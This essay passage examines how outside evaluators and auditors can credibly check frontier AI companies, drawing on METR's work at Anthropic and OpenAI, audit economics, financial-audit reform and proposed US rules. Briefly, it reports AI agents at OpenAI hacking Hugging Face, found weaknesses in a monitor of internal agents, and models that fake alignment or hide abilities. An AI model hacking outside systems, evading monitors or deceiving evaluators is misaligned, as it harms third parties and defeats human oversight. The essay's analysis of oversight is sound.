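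The redactions mattered much less in 2025 because METR was asking a different question, whether a model was likely to sabotage its developer. An evaluator can judge that mostly from the model's behaviour and the safeguards around it, and a company can describe much of that in public. But the best evidence of how fast a company's research is improving is the record of its improvements, which its competitors most want to see.

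### Two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic had published its own estimate of the acceleration in an August 2026 report on the risks of its models. METR read both the public version and a private one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and said this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic then added that exceeding a factor of two overall "seems plausible".

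Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so the public wording was literally correct for that indicator but gave readers a poor idea of how close Anthropic was to two.

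METR judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the later assessment of acceleration alongside Anthropic's safety policy, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

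Only someone with both versions could have found this discrepancy, because Anthropic had chosen a less informative sentence and left no visible redaction.

### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading AI companies and publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that the evaluators should have "editorial independence".

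The two companies were less accommodating in private, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Two people familiar with the negotiations said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Both feared that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to rivals. The companies discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. A third person said the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with the secrets a company values most, which leads to arguments and redactions.

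Reuters did not name the sources of these accounts, who may have had their own interests in the negotiations, but the accounts include dates. According to the summary in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, and by October 8 Anthropic's position seemed to have softened in talks with some evaluators.

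The companies' replies to Reuters were not a full denial. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. Firms new to its models need its approval for their reports until they know the models better. OpenAI said that it usually removes confidential details without seeking a veto over the full text, and that evaluators may disclose that it has made large cuts.

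### What Anthropic and METR agreed

Two days after the Reuters article, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. The study of acceleration was nearly over by then, so the limits on access during that study are not a good guide to what METR can see now.

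Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company does not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Anthropic says it will instead give evaluators deep access and let them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. It wants them to understand its systems nearly as well as it does. It says they should be experts in testing frontier models and able to recognise misleading results, such as those from a model that only pretends to share its developer's goals. They should also not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

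METR's published terms for the acceleration study gave it these protections:

- Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so.
- METR could also disclose whether any finding depended significantly on redacted information. It described every redaction that was important to its conclusions, at least in general terms.
- METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and took no payment.

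The right to describe redactions is especially useful because, without it, a company could remove an inconvenient fact and readers would not know that anything was missing. It also gives the company a reason to redact less, since an evaluator can tell the public how much evidence the company removed. But METR acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect METR's future access. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

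### Six days at OpenAI

METR has also worked inside OpenAI, but for much shorter periods. Earlier in 2026, AI agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the incident, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that they spent six days on site.

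Three investigators worked for six days, or at most 18 person-days, compared with about 140 for the study of acceleration at Anthropic. They asked fairly narrow questions about how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. Investigators can answer many of these from the agents' own records without learning how OpenAI trained them. Finding out whether managers had ignored warnings beforehand would take interviews and internal messages.

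OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research spend three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found several in the system as it existed up to July 21, 2026. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. A short follow-up visit could confirm whether it has, and would expose little that METR hasn't already seen.

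OpenAI and Anthropic have also reportedly discussed testing each other's models again. In 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models with some safeguards relaxed, and both published the results. Each company has more reason to hide its training methods from a direct rival than from any other outsider, so new tests will probably involve little more than sending questions to a model. Such tests can reveal bad behaviour, which rivals have the skill and motivation to find, but they cannot replace an evaluator who sees internal records. They would not have uncovered the difference between the two versions of Anthropic's August report.

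### Which motives fit?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both let outsiders publish unwelcome findings. METR criticised two of Anthropic's risk reports, and OpenAI let evaluators disclose weaknesses in its monitoring. A company that mainly wanted to hide defects would have tried to avoid those inspections, or at least to keep the results private.

The finding that the pace of Anthropic's research had doubled is weaker evidence of openness, because the company may have minded it less than it looks. Amodei had already warned publicly about AI speeding up its own development. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, and some investors might see faster progress as a reason to buy.

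Protecting secrets would explain the redactions in the acceleration study fairly well, since a competitor could use estimates of algorithmic progress. But such secrets lose their value over time, so if secrecy is the only concern, Anthropic should be willing to let METR publish most of the redacted figures after about a year.

Fear of leaks is a poor reason to demand control over a whole report. An evaluator who plans to take a secret to a rival will not publish it, so approving the text would not stop the leak. Limits on evaluators' outside work address that risk directly. A company can keep secrets out of the report by removing specific facts, as OpenAI says it does. A right to approve everything would also let the company soften a conclusion or delay bad news. Anthropic's explanation that new evaluators may misunderstand its models is reasonable, but the company could address mistakes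 by publishing a reply.

Secrecy is an even weaker explanation for the wording of the August report, because a rival would have gained nothing from reading "roughly two" instead of "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic may have wanted to avoid the questions a higher figure would raise, or its staff may have believed the true number was lower, as the private version suggests.

Midway through METR's eleven weeks, Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion. Computing figures are commercially sensitive, but METR was already looking at many of them in confidence and could have published just one percentage. Anthropic may have found the safety share embarrassingly small, or the split too difficult to measure because many experiments serve both purposes. METR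 did not see enough to determine which, so outsiders cannot tell either.

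## If the evidence stays secret, why believe the auditor?

When Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's estimate of the company's research speed, the public got a number and had to trust METR's judgement. Anyone who reads only an auditor's verdict can't tell whether the audit was careful, because a careless audit can also conclude that a company's controls are adequate.

This also weakens the test for claims of secrecy, because a firm hiding a defect has little reason to refuse an inspection if it can hire an auditor who won't look hard. The weight a verdict deserves therefore depends on the auditor's incentives.

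### A certifier that reveals nothing

In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), Alessandro Lizzeri studied a certifier that never lies but wants to earn as much as possible. It sets a fee and decides in advance how much of what it learns to publish.

The earlier model of verification costs, with product quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, can illustrate his result. If the certifier publishes each product's exact quality and charges a fee c, firms with a quality below 2c stay away. The certifier's average income per firm in the market is

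c × (1 − 2c)

This is highest at a fee of 0.25, when half the firms buy a certificate and the certifier earns 0.125 per firm.

Now suppose the certifier gives the same certificate to every firm that pays. If buyers assume that uncertified products are worthless, no firm can sell without a certificate. Certified products are worth 0.5 on average, so every firm will pay almost 0.5 for a certificate. The certifier earns four times as much as before, and buyers learn nothing about product quality.

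If some products do more harm than good, Lizzeri's certifier rejects them and passes all the others. Its certificate is then truthful, but it shows only that a product does not do more harm than good.

However, Lizzeri found that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything. A second certifier that publishes exact grades will attract the best firms, which lowers the average quality of the rest. But buyers in his model know each certifier's rule. If buyers can't tell a strict auditor from a lenient one, competition may instead help the lenient one, because firms will prefer it.

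Lizzeri's model does not describe METR, which takes no payment from the companies it reviews. It better fits a commercial auditor that certifies developers as following their own safety policies. If every developer passes, customers learn very little from the certificate. They would learn more if the auditor published its pass mark and the number of developers that had failed.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

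Lizzeri's certifier is at least honest. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested what makes auditors honest in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

The Indian state of Gujarat required plants with a high potential for pollution to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee, and the auditor's report went to the state regulator. Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, stayed in the ordinary system. For the others, the experiment made four changes:

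- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so the plants no longer paid them.
- Independent technical staff visited some of the plants soon after the auditor and measured the same pollutants again. The auditors knew that this could happen but not where.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

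Duflo and colleagues also had staff repeat measurements at plants in the ordinary system to check the auditors' accuracy. The auditors had reported that about 7 percent of plants broke the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the true figure was 59 percent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the old system's problem was its incentives, not a shortage of honest people.

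The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear once the regulator received accurate reports.

The experiment tested the changes together, so it does not show how much each one contributed. Random assignment alone might have done little if auditors could still have invented readings without anyone checking them.

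### Would the same changes work for AI auditors?

Central payment would be the easiest to copy. A government or industry body could charge each developer a fee and pay the auditors from it, so no auditor would depend on pleasing a particular client.

Random assignment needs a pool of auditors. If only three organisations can audit a frontier model, and two of them already work for a developer's competitors, only one is left to assign. Assigning a new auditor each year would also expose the developer's secrets to more people. A regulator could instead choose an auditor and keep the same one for several years, which would still prevent the developer from shopping for a lenient one.

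Repeat checks of AI audits would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second team could measure the same chimney a few days later. A second team can rerun a test on a stored copy of a model, but a conclusion of low sabotage risk is partly a matter of opinion. Two honest teams might disagree, so it would be unfair to cut an auditor's pay for reaching a different conclusion from the second team.

The small number of audits is another difficulty. If inspectors recheck a random fifth of auditors' work, a pollution auditor who falsifies ten readings has about an 89 percent chance of being caught at least once, while an AI auditor who softens one report has only a 20 percent chance. Because there are so few frontier developers, inspectors could instead recheck part of every audit. In the earlier example of a $2 billion secret, adding three re-checkers to a team of ten raises the expected loss from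 leaks from about $20 million to $26 million, which seems a modest price for a more believable verdict.

### How financial auditors handle secrets

Investors rely on financial audits although they never see most of the evidence. In the United States, much of the system that supports this trust dates from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

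The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars a public company's auditor from also designing its financial systems or keeping its books. The partner who leads the audit must hand it over after five years. A committee of the company's board hires the auditor, rather than the managers who prepared the accounts, though the company still pays.

Auditors must also keep their working papers for seven years. The papers record what the auditors did, what evidence they saw and why they reached their conclusions, in enough detail for an experienced auditor with no connection to the work to follow them.

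The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that the act created, reads these papers in confidence. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and others at least once every three years. Its reports describe audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion but don't name the client, so the public learns something about the auditor without learning the client's secrets. Criticisms of the firm's quality controls stay private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

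Some evidence suggests that inspections help. Several countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect their auditors, even those whose clients sold shares in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, found that auditors open to inspection were more likely than those that were not to warn that a client might fail or had weak financial controls.

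The failures of financial auditing are also useful to AI auditors:

- Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for its audit in 2000 and $27 million for other services, so an honest dispute over the accounts could have cost it both. Its staff later shredded documents about Enron. Working papers are of little use if the auditor can destroy them.
- KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG staff then reviewed and revised the working papers for some of those audits. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Secrets can leak from the inspectors of auditors, too.
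- EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for years before €1.9 billion turned out to be missing in 2020. For several years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the bank in Singapore directly whether the money was there.

Even ordinary audits often fall short. The PCAOB found that 46 percent of the audits it reviewed in 2023 lacked enough evidence on at least one important point. The accounts may still have been accurate, and the rate for all audits is probably lower because the board deliberately picks many risky ones. But these problems persisted two decades after the reforms, in a profession with detailed standards and many qualified people.

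An AI audit's working papers would reveal the developer's secrets, so it may be safer to have the developer store them while the auditor keeps a digital fingerprint of them. An inspector could then use the fingerprint to check that neither side had altered the papers.

### Assurance levels

A reader who cannot see the evidence can at least know what kind of evidence the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, and an auditor would state which one applies alongside its conclusions.

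At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly assesses a particular system. Brundage and colleagues call this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. At AAL-2, the auditor needs more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and examines risks across the whole company, including those from models that only its staff use. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important.

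These levels would stop a short API test from passing as a full audit. They would not show whether an auditor, even one with AAL-2 access, was competent or had softened its conclusions.

Brundage and colleagues therefore also propose that auditors disclose their financial ties to developers. They recommend standard contract terms, to make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period for anyone moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

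To enforce the standards, they propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also propose that companies, insurers and philanthropists fund public assessments of how good the audits are.

Audits of AI can go out of date within days, because companies change their models and the software around them. Each finding would therefore state the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. A customer could then tell that an audit of last month's model did not cover this month's, even without knowing how the two differed.

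### Is the science ready for verdicts?

The PCAOB's inspectors can check an audit against detailed accounting and auditing rules. No similar rules exist for the risk that people lose control of AI, which is the main concern of *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra is an evaluator at METR but wrote the piece in a personal capacity.

Cotra argues that it is too early to focus on verification, because developers' claims about the risk that a powerful model would try to undermine human control are too vague for anyone to prove or disprove. No settled method exists for measuring this risk, and a good score on a safety benchmark may only show that training taught the model to do well on it. She would rather outside investigators work as scientists do, forming hypotheses and looking for many kinds of evidence, then publish as much of it as they can.

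She gives three reasons for publishing the evidence. Companies could learn from one another's safety work in enough detail to try it themselves, which is hard to arrange in private between competitors. Scientists outside the companies, who gain less from faster development, could help set standards. And readers could judge the evaluators. If evaluators publish only an overall judgement, a company can hire a friendly evaluator without anyone noticing.

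The last reason addresses the same problem as the repeat measurements in the Gujarat experiment. When the evidence is public, anyone can check the auditor's reasoning without organising or paying for a second team. Readers still have to trust that the auditor reported the evidence truthfully, as Cotra acknowledges, but they no longer have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

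Her first reason is harder for companies to accept, because the benefit she describes is a spillover, which a firm guarding a secret wants to prevent. This objection is strong when the secret is a method for making models more capable, but weaker when it is a method for monitoring them, since rivals who copied it would mostly make their own models safer. Some methods do both, and a company and an evaluator could reasonably disagree about how to classify them.

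Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time rule out complete openness. The investigation of how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face came close to the openness she wants. The investigators published an appendix on their methods, though not their prompts or code, and she thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. METR had to leave far more out of its study of research speed at Anthropic.

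Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, argue that publication alone cannot create well-founded trust, because many details are legitimately confidential and need experts to interpret them. A confidential verdict is reasonable when the question has a clear answer, such as whether the model on sale is the one that passed the tests. Cotra's argument is stronger when experts could read the same evidence differently, because a single confidential verdict hides their disagreement.

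If the evidence on a disputed question has to stay secret, a second group of experts could read it in confidence and publish its own conclusion, including any dissent.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor its models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

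On December 3 the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on dates. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

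The companies choose their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did. The auditor reports to the board committee, and Mascellino's account of the terms mentions no duty to publish. The accord is voluntary, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that missed a deadline would face bad publicity and perhaps the president's disapproval.

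Signing the accord is therefore weak evidence that a company has nothing to hide, because a company with a serious defect could sign it, pick a lenient auditor, and keep the report private. Which auditor a company chooses and whether it lets that auditor publish will be more informative.

Professional auditors have noticed the gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not specify who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls to assess them, or agree on a scope that leaves out the largest risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the assessors' work.

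Schellman, the company Desai runs, sells accredited AI assessments, so it would gain from rules that favoured accredited firms. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, acknowledges the profession's interest, arguing that a credible market protects both the public and careful auditors whose competitors undercut them.

The argument is still sound, because in Gujarat an honest auditor risked losing clients to one who reported whatever the plant wanted. The auditors' interest matters more when deciding what qualifications to require. Experience with financial controls does not teach someone to detect a model that hides its abilities, and a rule based on existing accreditations could exclude small research groups that know how to detect one.

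### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill with sponsors from both parties, would require a yearly audit for large developers and, for the very largest, continuing assessment as well by a licensed "independent verification organization." The table compares these requirements with the accord.

| | White House accord | Yearly audit under the bill | Licensed verifier under the bill |
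|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | The six companies that signed | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years |
| Question | Do the controls work? | Did the developer follow its own safety framework? | Do the framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
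| Who chooses the auditor | The company | The developer, but neither side may have a financial interest in the other | The developer, from firms with a government licence |
| What the public sees | No stated duty to publish | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | The same, after each report |
| Penalty for default | None announced | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

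For the yearly audit, the developer can restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to work on site. The auditor's payment cannot depend on the result, but an auditor that wants the job again next year still has a reason to please the developer. Finding that a developer followed its own framework also provides little assurance if the framework is weak.

The rules for licensed verifiers are much stronger. At least every six months, a verifier sends its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it before officials see it. The report must describe any important limits on the verifier's access. If the department or an attorney general thinks a redaction in the public version goes too far, the department reviews it within 30 days and can read the full text. California's SB 53 has no such procedure.

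The bill also lets the Commerce Department order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, similar to Gujarat's repeat measurements. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be too dangerous, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer failed to act.

However, the bill would bar lawsuits against a licensed verifier over a catastrophe unless the verifier's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. This protection may be necessary to attract verifiers, because few firms could survive a claim for a billion dollars of damage. But it leaves the loss of a licence as the main penalty for careless work, and officials may hesitate to revoke a licence if the country has only two or three verifiers. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report each year on whether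 there are enough verifiers and whether they are independent of the industry.

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. If a developer writes its explanation of a release decision months later, when the auditor asks, it can leave out the objections to the release. The bill requires verifiers and the largest developers to keep the materials behind each report for five years, but these materials are only useful if they include records made at the time.

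The House received the *FRONTIER Act* on July 23, 2026, and referred it to two committees (LegiScan, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Duball writes that Trump still opposes federal AI legislation.

OpenAI's support for a federal audit bill, reported in CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, is better evidence of openness than its signature on the accord, because the bill would give officials the unredacted reports and let them challenge the company's redactions. But the bill would also stop states from imposing new auditing and transparency duties of their own for catastrophic risks, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A developer might therefore accept a federal audit mainly to avoid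 several different state ones.
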